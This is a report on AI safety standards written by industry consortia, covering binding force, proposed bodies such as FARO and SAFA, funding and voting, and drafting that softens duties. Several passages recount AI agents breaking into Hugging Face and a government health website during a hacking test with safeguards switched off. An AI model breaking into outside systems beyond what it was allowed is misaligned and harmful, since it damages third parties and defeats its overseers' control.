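# AI safety standards written by industry consortia: how binding they become and which clauses end up optional

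## What a safety standard is and when it binds

An AI safety standard is a published document of agreed requirements or recommendations for building, testing or releasing AI systems, precise enough that someone can check a company against it. National standards bodies write some standards through international committees, government agencies write others, and associations of companies write or sponsor more. Few have legal force when published. A standard begins to bind when a customer, an association, a legislature or a regulator makes something depend on compliance with it, which may never happen.

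*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) describes international standards as documents developed through a consensus-building process, approved by a recognised body and reviewed every few years. People in AI policy debates use "standard" more loosely, for almost any common text that companies agree to follow.

A consortium is a group of organisations, mostly companies, that writes standards under its own membership rules. Many of the texts discussed here concern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nobody has settled where the frontier begins. *Our mission*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of such developers, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This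 threshold rises as models improve. Google's policy paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a fixed threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a training run, until experts can write a test based on what a model can do.

A supplier sells a frontier developer something it needs, such as chips, cloud computing, training data or model testing. The buyer is whoever purchases at a given link in the supply chain, so a developer is the buyer when it orders a safety test and the seller when a hospital licenses its model. Conformity assessment is any procedure a company uses to show that it meets a standard, from signing its own declaration to hiring an outside certifier. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, funded by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency. The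 usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### Levels of binding force

A public pledge is the loosest arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page about internal controls and audits. Trump said of the accord, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A voluntary standard is usually far more detailed than a pledge, but it needs no signature. Any company may follow ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on managing AI risk, in full, in part or not at all.

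A contract can make a standard enforceable in court without changing the standard's text. For example, if a bank buying access to a model requires the developer to hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, the bank has a claim if the developer loses the certificate. A condition of sale or membership has a similar effect without negotiation, since everyone who wants to sell or join faces the same terms. Under the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria, a company must publish its guidelines for evaluating and mitigating the risks of frontier models, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and commit to three years of financial support.

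Legislatures can give a standard more or less force when they cite it in law. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal) gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The company can instead prove its compliance some other way. For one subject, the labelling of AI-generated media, Google's paper proposes that Congress simply require technical standards of the kind that companies now adopt by choice.

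Short of becoming a statute, a privately written standard is most binding when a body with delegated authority enforces it. The AI example is still a proposal, Google's plan for a "frontier AI regulatory organization" modeled on FINRA and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability rules for the power grid. Both are private, industry-funded bodies that write binding rules for their members, and a federal agency supervises each one and can veto its rules.

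A standard can move through several of these levels without any change to its wording, because its level depends on the consequences others have attached to it. Knowing that a company "follows the standard" is therefore of little use without also knowing what the company would lose by stopping.

### Four questions inside the word "binding"

People who call a standard binding may mean that it applies to the companies that matter, that its wording leaves them no choice, that someone checks compliance, or that breaches are penalized. A standard can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, a clause may have strict wording but no one to verify compliance, and a heavy fine has no effect on a company outside the standard's scope.

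The White House Accord covers six of the most important companies in the field. According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the text states what companies "should" do. In formal standards, "should" marks a recommendation, "shall" a requirement, and "may" a permission. The companies are to work with an independent outside auditor, which is more checking than most pledges include, but the Accord doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it provides for no penalties and no supervising agency.

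On 3 December 2026 the signatories and the administration set deadlines for some of these commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists an external auditor for each company by 31 December, minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and a board committee that the companies "will aim to" convene by the same day. The deadlines make a failure easier to see but do not change its consequences.

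Australia is taking the opposite approach to the Accord, which is clear about whom it covers but vague about consequences. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for every frontier AI company operating in the country. The plan is firm about consequences, but its reach is still unclear. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that no draft law exists yet and that the government has not set the threshold for "frontier".

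| | White House Accord | Frontier Model Forum membership | Australian plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it reaches | Six signatories | Companies that apply to join | Frontier companies operating in Australia; threshold undecided |
| Wording | "should" | "must" | Mandatory duties, not yet drafted |
| Who checks | An outside auditor that each company hires | The Forum, on evidence from the applicant | A new regulator, with the Australian AI Safety Institute |
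| What follows a breach | No penalty | An applicant stays out; no stated penalty for a member that lapses | "Significant penalties", amounts undecided |
| Source | National Law Review | Frontier Model Forum | Piper Alderman |

Reach is the easiest of the four to overlook. In the "Paris call for AI safety and security" of November 2026, six countries and ten AI companies promised, among other things, to develop common technical standards and follow them. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed. Much frontier AI development would therefore fall outside the standards even if every signatory complied fully.

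### Who writes the standards

Six bodies do much of the work at the end of 2026, and they are very different kinds of organisation.

The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, identifies good practice and supports standards work. Its member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on its operating board. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reported that the Accord's signatories agreed in December to coordinate through the Forum.

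ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the joint AI subcommittee of the two main international standards organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It wrote ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001.

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a committee of two European standards organisations, drafts the harmonised standards for the AI Act. Its wording therefore has a legal weight that SC 42's texts lack unless Europe adopts them.

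The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, already does some of the testing of frontier models, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Government testing before release is voluntary under the regime that the president ordered in June 2026 for examining frontier models, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

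MLCommons is a consortium of companies and academic groups that became known for its benchmarks of AI hardware speed. It now also publishes AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots on their responses to hazardous requests.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a specification for attaching a cryptographically signed record of origin and edits to an image, video or sound file. Google says Congress should require this standard, among others.

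SC 42 and JTC 21 are formal bodies in which countries take part through their national standards organisations, which send delegations of experts. The experts draft, the public can comment, and the national members vote. The process commonly takes around three years, and it gives a small country or a consumer group at least a way to object. Consortium members are companies that pay to belong, and they set their own procedure. They can publish within months, and they have the engineers who know how the newest models behave. Outsiders often see a draft only after the members have finished debating it, if they see one at all.

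The distinction is not clean, because large companies employ many of the experts on national delegations, and some consortia publish their drafts and invite comment. Still, who takes part in writing AI standards has become contested. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that nobody disputes that AI needs guardrails: "The dispute is over who writes them" (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

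### Why developers ask for common standards

Frontier developers wrote their own safety rules for years, and in 2026 several of them began to ask for shared ones. Google called in June for a unified framework for the leading labs, and by September it was planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI with OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The developers were pushed to do this by incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into outside systems. 李 reports that a group of OpenAI agents entered one of these systems, the code-sharing site Hugging Face, during a safety test. One company's accident can lead to rules for all of them. Australia announced a plan covering every frontier company in the country on the day it published the recommendations of a review into OpenAI agents' infiltration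 of a government health website.

The other reason lies in the rules the companies already have. Each large developer publishes a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. In a research memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with established risk-management standards: ISO 31000 (which applies to any organisation), ISO/IEC 23894, and safety standards from fields such as medical devices. They compared them at each stage of risk management, from assigning responsibility to deciding what to do about a risk.

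The frameworks share an outline but differ on the points that a common standard would have to settle. Most do not define risk. OpenAI explicitly measures "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to some baseline, and others seem to assume something similar. Most set their thresholds by capability, while Meta sometimes sets them by outcome. OpenAI has two tiers, "high" and "critical", while Amazon has a single threshold for each kind of risk. Even within one company's framework, it is unclear whether the same tier number means the same level of danger in biology as in automated AI research. Meta ties its thresholds directly to a decision to stop development, withhold release or release the model. Microsoft compares the risk before and after safeguards and also weighs a model's benefits against the remaining risk.

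The AI frameworks are far from a mature standard like aviation's, which limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. The AI frameworks mostly describe a catastrophe in words and name the capability that might lead to it, with no stated probability and often no reason for the chosen threshold. Two developers could therefore faithfully follow their own frameworks and accept quite different levels of risk, and an outsider reading both could not tell which accepted more.

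The comparison also found gaps in the formal standards. They were written mainly for AI systems with a specific application, and ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover serious incident reporting. Such standards also rarely include testing by outsiders or early-warning results that trigger a deeper evaluation. The companies' frameworks include these things, at least in part. Ziosi and colleagues therefore recommend combining the companies' concrete mechanisms with the discipline of the older standards. A developer would then have to justify each threshold, connect it to severity and likelihood, and specify beforehand what a bad result will lead to.

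The memo relies on published texts and acknowledges that companies may do some of the missing reasoning in private. Some of its authors work for organisations that write or promote standards, including MLCommons and the Standards Council of Canada, so their sympathy for formal standards is unsurprising. Anyone can check the documents for the gaps, but the documents change quickly. The memo covers version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, and by June 2026 Google was referring readers to version 3.1. By contrast, ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the IEC's review periods run from three to twelve years.

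## Setting up the body: members, funding, votes and scope

Before anyone drafts a clause, the founders of a standards body have to decide who may join, who pays, who votes, which models the rules cover and whether a government can overrule the result. Mistakes here are hard to undo because the members and directors who benefit from them usually have to approve any change.

Three designs for a common American body appeared in 2026. Google published the first, a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), in June. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His plan differs from Google's on several points. The third design is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning together.

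The first two plans are publicly available, but most public information about SAFA comes from unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body that grew out of Hassabis's idea, The Straits Times reported. The name and timetable come from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on people familiar with the matter, who said the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan, who summarised the report for The Next Web, noted that the publication had not verified it. The other details of SAFA below reached the public the same way, mostly through 李's summary.

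The three bodies would do somewhat different work. Google's would check developers' safety and security practices before a model's launch in the United States, and would keep a collection of standards and benchmarks. Hassabis's would test the models, together with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories. According to 李, SAFA would support third-party tests, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run its own tests. Some members doubted that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had the resources to do enough testing.

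| | FARO | Hassabis's Standards Body | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Companies that have developed a frontier model | Labs whose models reach set benchmark scores | Undecided |
| Money | Industry | "Likely mostly" industry | Unknown |
| Board | Independent directors and industry representatives | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Unknown; candidates for top posts under discussion |
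| Models covered | 10^26 training operations at first, then a capability test | Benchmarks that the body sets and updates | Benchmarks that SAFA has yet to write |
| Government | A federal agency supervises, with a veto | Federal oversight | No government oversight |
| Source | Google | Hassabis | 李; The Information |

### Who may join

Under Google's plan, a company becomes a member once it has developed a frontier model. If a law backed the plan, a developer could not opt out by declining an invitation. Hassabis would begin with volunteers and make review compulsory once the tests were shown to work. Until then he relies on status to attract developers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* quotes him calling the designation "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". Prestige may well attract a company that is raising money or selling to banks, but a developer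 that competes on price or gives its models away has less reason to care about it.

The SAFA working group has not decided how companies would join. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably not take part in the first round of evaluations, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. That would leave three companies with similar businesses to write the first rules, and everyone else would join on terms already fixed.

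The drafting group's membership affects what the rules contain. Open-source developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run a copy. A clause that orders a developer to withdraw a faulty model within a day suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, but a company that has published the weights can't comply because it can't recall the copies. If nobody in the group publishes weights, the group could easily miss this problem or see no reason to fix it.

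A small group also has advantages, because its members can agree faster and adopt demanding rules that a larger group would weaken to keep its least willing member. The Frontier Model Forum started small, with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as founders. By July 2026, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral. Google suggests that a FARO could base safety rules on the Forum's guidelines, alongside standards from ISO and the American National Standards Institute. Rules that began as the Forum's internal consensus could then bind companies that never belonged to it, and member companies would have influenced those rules before the new body's board voted on anything.

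One person who took part in Forum-related work doubted that another organisation would solve much. According to 李, this person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new institution.

The wider alternative gives seats to people from outside the industry. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations critique by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, would reserve places for allied governments and public-interest organisations. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All three expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist an American body funded by American companies. Such resistance would be a problem for Google, which hopes for reciprocity agreements under which other countries would automatically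 accept a model that the FARO had verified. Foreign governments have little reason to sign one if they have no say in the tests.

### Who pays

The main arguments for industry funding are that it would pay for expert staff and computing power. Google argues that an industry-funded body could offer market salaries to hire staff who understand frontier models, including some with security clearances. Hassabis adds that the money could cover the computing power needed for large-scale tests. Kahn (2026) points out in *A FINRA for AI?* that the idea is also easier to sell to the White House if taxpayers don't fund it. Even Nguyen and colleagues, who distrust industry funding, accept that AI companies now employ much of the scarce expertise.

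The objection is that a body may go easy on the firms that pay its bills. Nguyen and colleagues compare the plan with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. Kahn collects several complaints about FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator that all three designs draw on. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring brokerages over investors. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting examined the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA labelled none, but SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it, based on public records of client complaints, regulatory events and ties to brokers from expelled firms.

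SLCG's count is the most concrete of these complaints, though the firm advises lawyers in securities disputes and the count covers only a single power in its first year. None of the complaints compares FINRA with a tax-funded regulator doing the same job. They show that an industry-funded regulator can be lenient, but not that the funding caused the leniency.

Nguyen and colleagues propose to split the work into three parts with separate finances:

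- Specifications, which define what counts as "safe" and "tested". Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for these.
- Infrastructure, meaning the shared software and instruments for testing. Companies would pay for it through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
- Evaluations of the models. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry these out, for instance the research institute RAND together with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights nonprofit.

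The companies would still pay for the expensive equipment but would lose their financial hold over what counts as a pass. Of the proposals here, this one deals most directly with the conflict of interest, since it doesn't depend on directors being brave. But companies could still influence the standard by choosing which instruments to build first, even if they never paid a drafter. If the shared software measures cyberattacks well and deception badly, for example, the people writing the specifications will find it easier to set a threshold for cyberattacks than for deception.

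The plan also does not say where neutral funding would come from. The obvious source is the federal budget, which would free the drafters from the companies but tie them to whoever holds office. CAISI's recent history is not encouraging. Its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic, and Kahn reports that the centre was believed to have lost influence in fights between departments.

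The terms of payment matter as much as the source. If three companies each pay a third of the budget one year at a time, any of them can cut the body's income by a third by leaving after a bad result, and the staff know it. A multiyear commitment like the Frontier Model Forum's weakens that threat. Nguyen and colleagues propose putting both money and access to models in the same multiyear agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either one. They write that outside evaluators currently work under non-disclosure agreements and need the company's permission for each release.

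### Who votes

Google describes a board of independent directors and industry representatives but does not specify the proportion of each. It wants the two groups to balance safety and security against "bold innovation and speed to market in a global race". A director who voted to loosen a test because it delayed releases would therefore be acting within the board's mandate.

Hassabis mentions independent technical experts and open-source representatives but not seats for the large developers, although Kahn presumes they would have some. TechCentral describes a board with an independent majority, plus members from industry, government and the open-source community, but Hassabis does not promise that majority in his essay. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors. Nguyen and colleagues note that people still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members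 acquire new conflicts of interest and the board's attention moves away from public priorities.

How much power an independent majority has also depends on the voting rule. Suppose a board has five independent directors and four from companies. If five votes are enough to adopt a standard, the independents can pass one even if all four company directors oppose it. If adoption takes two-thirds, or six votes, the independents need at least one company director, and the four company directors can block any text by voting together. Many organisations like supermajorities because they protect minorities, but here the minority would be the regulated firms. Neither Google nor Hassabis gives a voting rule.

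Nor do they define "independent". A retired executive with shares in a developer might qualify under a loose definition, as might an academic whose laboratory depends on donated computing time. The names discussed for SAFA show how hard the choice is. According to 李, the candidates for its leading posts include:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden
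- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor

The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the testing nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano knows the subject as well as almost anyone, but he would be advising on rules for OpenAI. The working group had not yet formally approached some of these people, and its sources could not say whether all of them were still being considered.

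Directors usually vote on a text that someone else has prepared, so the drafters can have more influence than the board. Hassabis proposes that the body develop its first tests in consultation with the frontier developers and revise them perhaps every quarter. Later it would gain the expertise to write tests the developers had not seen, so that they could not tune a model to pass. A new body probably needs the companies' help at first, but the early tests may stay in use after that need has passed, because staff and customers get used to them and results from a different test are hard to compare with earlier ones. Formal committees offer only partial protection against this problem, since many of their experts work for the companies.

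Founders can also limit what a vote may do. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have a public regulator set standards using evidence from industry, government and independent researchers. The standards could never fall below a level already set. If a private body's charter included that rule, even a board captured by its members could not lower the standards, though it could refuse to raise them. But tests go out of date. A benchmark that every model passes is useless, and Hassabis rightly wants to retire such tests. The charter would therefore have to protect the level of safety while leaving the board free to change how it is measured.

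### Which models the rules cover

Google would start with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which other regulations already use. A developer can calculate the figure from its own hardware and running time, so the rule is easy to apply and hard to dispute. Google concedes that the count is a poor measure of danger, because it covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. NIST or the FARO itself would therefore write a replacement based on whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

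Hassabis would use benchmark scores from the beginning to decide which models count as "frontier", and update them as AI improves. The threshold could rise with the field or stay fixed. If a model must be among the best in the world to qualify, one that could help someone make a pathogen in 2027 might drop out of scope in 2028 because better models had overtaken it, even though it would be just as useful for making the pathogen. A fixed test of dangerous capability avoids this, but it brings more developers into scope each year as the technology gets cheaper, eventually including start-ups and universities that cannot afford a month of testing. Hassabis exempts non-frontier models from such groups, so a moving threshold would keep the burden on a few rich companies but exclude models that are still dangerous and no longer among the best.

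A body that writes its own test also decides whom its rules cover. Under Google's plan, the test also determines membership, so adjusting the threshold could bring in a critic or keep one out. Google's suggestion that NIST might write the test offers some protection, but only if the founders choose NIST over the FARO. 李 reports that SAFA itself would set the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation.

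Checks before release leave another gap because they can come too late. Hassabis's body would see a model up to 30 days before release, and Google's would verify a company's practices before a launch on the US market. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) recounts that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test of their hacking abilities, with the usual safeguards deliberately switched off, so a check before release would have come too late. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, describes risks as now arising earlier, during development. Google would collect standards for building and testing models as well as for deploying them, which covers part of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues cover more of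 it by asking for access to unreleased models that companies use internally.

Hassabis wants his standards to apply to frontier models from any country, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. TechCentral observes that he does not explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to submit their models. Kahn notes that if passing the review became a condition of sale in the United States, foreign companies that wanted American customers would have to take part. A government building a model for its own military would not have to, and Kahn points out that such a model could endanger people everywhere.

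### Whether a government can overrule it

Google lists the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments as possible supervisors. In July, the White House was considering a plan for a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn summarises. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it.

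The plan then stalled. According to 李, the White House had drafted an executive order, but progress stopped after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan says only that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. The two explanations are compatible, but both come from the same report by The Information, so they do not corroborate each other. The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections.

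A body without government involvement was a second choice for all three companies. Google had asked for federal supervision in June. That month OpenAI published a blueprint for strengthening CAISI as the government's leading institute in the field, according to a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). TechCentral reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted an agency like the US aviation regulator, with statutory power to block unsafe models.

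How much the companies lost with the federal supervisor depends on the powers it would have had. An agency with only a veto can stop a board from loosening a rule but can't make it write a strict one, so the veto offers no protection while the body has no rules. A stronger supervisor can order the body to address a particular risk by a set date, or amend a draft itself. Google mentions a veto but doesn't say whether the supervisor would have these other powers.

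Government control also carries risks. According to TechCentral, the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June showed that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight, and critics feared a federally backed body would make this easier. An administration can also weaken a standard or lose interest in it. Tests for dangerous capabilities will also produce secret results. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the body would become a prime target for spies and might turn into an arm of the intelligence services. They propose a small group of cleared intelligence staff who would tell the test designers about real threats without writing the tests. The public would see general ratings, the developer would receive its confidential findings, and only the details of dangerous capabilities would be classified. They want this division in place before the first sensitive result, because officials tend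 to expand secrecy when nobody has defined its limits.

A government can also take part solely as an adviser. The AI Security Institute offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort on technical standards and says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. Its expertise may well improve the tests, but the institute has no way to insist when the companies disagree with its advice.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who directs research at the safety nonprofit LawZero, accepts a voluntary start as a practical matter. Kahn quotes him telling reporters that the plan needs "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, along with independent audits. SAFA has no such public roadmap, and Stan notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers it would have.

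### The cartel objection

Competitors who agree on common rules can use them against rivals who were not part of the agreement. This suspicion is behind the "cartel" charge made by Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez. According to *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026), he told a conference in Toronto that the risks are real and that solutions should come from the public and governments, with industry consulted. He called it a red flag that Amodei had asked for looser antitrust rules so that companies could cooperate on safety.

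An opinion article in Il Foglio about Amodei's September call to slow AI development gives an economic reason why a company might support rules that also bind it. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to its training and deployment, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Economists call this tactic raising rivals' costs. A rule that costs every company $20 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion and 20% of the revenue of one earning $100 million, so the larger company may welcome it. The article also cites the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists", the observation that a regulation often has one group of supporters with moral reasons and another with financial ones, and argues that in this case the two groups are the same people.

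The incentive is real, but it is weak evidence of a plot, because a company that sincerely feared its own technology would ask for much the same rules. The founding documents are better evidence. Hassabis's plan exempts non-frontier models, opens the "Frontier Lab" designation to any organisation that meets the benchmarks and gives open-source representatives a place on the board. A small company with modest models would pay nothing under the plan, but it could still lose customers if they came to treat the designation as a mark of quality. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the situation became serious enough. Safety might one day require that, but antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

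Meta and Nvidia object for other reasons. Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity "not grounded on science", The Straits Times reported. The companies' case against a new body is easiest to defend on those grounds, because an institution founded on a mistaken forecast would go on slowing development long after the mistake had become obvious. Il Foglio similarly complains that Amodei predicts hundreds of billions of dollars in damage from a swarm of AI agents within six to twelve months without explaining how he got that figure. The reply is that no forecast was needed, because the break-in at Hugging Face had already happened. Meta and Nvidia have since signed the White House Accord, so they seem more willing to accept internal controls than a common regulator.

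Gomez does not object to common standards as such, since Cohere signed the Paris call in November alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, as BetaKit reports. The loss of federal oversight weakens his complaint in one respect, because raising rivals' costs works best when the state imposes the rule on everyone. Without the state behind it, SAFA could put pressure on Cohere only through customers and others who chose to demand its approval. But the loss also strengthens his complaint, because if the three founders wrote a rule that shut smaller companies out, no supervising agency could strike it down and Cohere would have to turn to the courts.

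## Drafting the clauses: how a requirement becomes optional

Drafters can make a rule effectively optional without anyone voting against it. They change a verb, add "as appropriate" or let each company choose its own pass mark, and the sentence still reads like a requirement. They often do this because a member objected and the others wanted to finish.

### From proposal to publication

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives (2026) sets out how ISO and IEC develop international standards. A project starts with a proposal, often from a national standards body. The committee's participating members, the countries that have committed to voting and contributing, usually have 12 weeks to vote on it. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must nominate experts to do the work. These experts form a working group, which writes a working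 draft and revises it until the group agrees.

The whole committee then comments on the draft for eight to 16 weeks. It has to answer every comment and may go through several more versions. When the chair judges that the participating members agree, every national body gets 12 weeks to vote on an "enquiry draft". If this vote leads to technical changes, a final six-week vote normally follows, and by then nobody can alter the substance. Publication takes up to six more weeks.

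To pass either of these votes, a draft needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count. If 24 countries vote, all of them participating members, and the result is 17 to seven, the draft fails because 29% of the votes are against it, even though 71% are in favour.

Before the enquiry vote, the committee decides by consensus, which the rules define as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Opposition is "sustained" only if an important part of the interests concerned maintains it in minuted meetings, and the committee's leaders decide case by case who qualifies. They must hear the objectors and try in good faith to satisfy them, but objectors have only a right of appeal and cannot veto a decision. This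 gives the chair a lot of discretion. On an AI committee, a chair would struggle to dismiss an objection shared by most of the large developers, but might record an objection from a single consumer group and proceed.

The rules also make weakening a clause the easiest way to settle many disagreements. A country that will approve a draft only if it is changed must vote no and give technical reasons, and the committee must then make every attempt to resolve the objection. ISO/IEC automatically cancel a project that hasn't reached the final vote after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. If several countries object to a clause beginning "The developer shall", the committee can spend months looking for a better requirement, or it can avoid the delay by changing "shall" to "should".

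### "Shall", "should" and "may"

The drafting rules that ISO/IEC (2021) publish as Part 2 of the Directives give each verb a fixed meaning.

| Verb | Meaning | Can a company disregard it and still claim to conform? |
|---|---|---|
| shall | A requirement, which someone must be able to verify objectively | No |
| should | A recommendation: one course is particularly suitable, but others remain open | Yes |
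| may | A permission | Yes |
| can | Something is possible, or someone is able to do it | Yes, because there is nothing to comply with |
| must | A constraint from outside the document, such as a law | Yes, though the outside law still applies |

The last row is easy to misread because ordinary readers take "must" as the strongest word, and other organisations use it that way. Under the keyword guidelines of OASIS, a consortium that writes software standards, "MUST" in capitals marks a requirement, while "must" in lower case only describes an intended effect. A clause copied from one body's documents into another's can therefore gain or lose force even if its wording stays the same.

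A clause also becomes optional when drafters put it in an informative annex, because a company can ignore everything there and still conform. The normative parts of a standard set out its scope and provisions, and the informative parts help people understand or use it.

Part 2 also allows only verifiable requirements and bans subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong". This rule suits physical products such as tables, but it is harder to apply to AI. There is no agreed test to show that a model will never deceive its users, so a drafter who follows the rule can't write "The model shall not deceive users". The drafter can recommend honesty or require something verifiable, such as a record of the tests for deception. Careful drafting therefore moves the requirement from the model's behaviour to the developer's documentation, even if nobody on the committee wants a weak standard.

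Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German occupational safety organisation, warn that ignoring a recommendation can be risky, because a judge or contractual partner might decide that the company knew about it and should have followed it. They advise committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary and, if it isn't, to consider leaving the matter out.

### Eight ways to soften a duty

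The easiest drafting device to spot is a weaker verb, such as "should" in the White House Accord. The signatories later promised that they "will aim to" convene board committees, so a company that tries and fails to do so has still kept its promise.

Drafters can include a subject without requiring anything by putting it in an informative annex. Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, lists safety, security, robustness and fairness among the objectives an organisation might have. Because the annex is informative, it does not require organisations to adopt any of them.

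Adding "as appropriate" to a requirement leaves its verb unchanged but lets the company decide whether it applies. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The commitments don't specify who decides what is appropriate, so each company does. Yet some risks arise during development, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The phrase is reasonable for small experimental models, which hardly need a full assessment, but a drafter could exempt them by stating the size or capability at which the duty begins.

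A strict duty can apply to only a few companies if its threshold is high. For example, California's SB 53 reserves its fullest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. This spares start-ups, but a reader can't tell how much a "shall" achieves without knowing how many models are above the threshold.

Other clauses require a company to meet a criterion it sets itself. Ziosi and colleagues describe how Anthropic's 2025 framework left the final decision on whether certain measures were sufficient to its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive, who would share their plans with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This was a real duty, because the two officials had to reach a decision and tell others about it. But an outsider could show a breach only if the officials skipped a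 step, since the framework gave no external measure of "sufficient".

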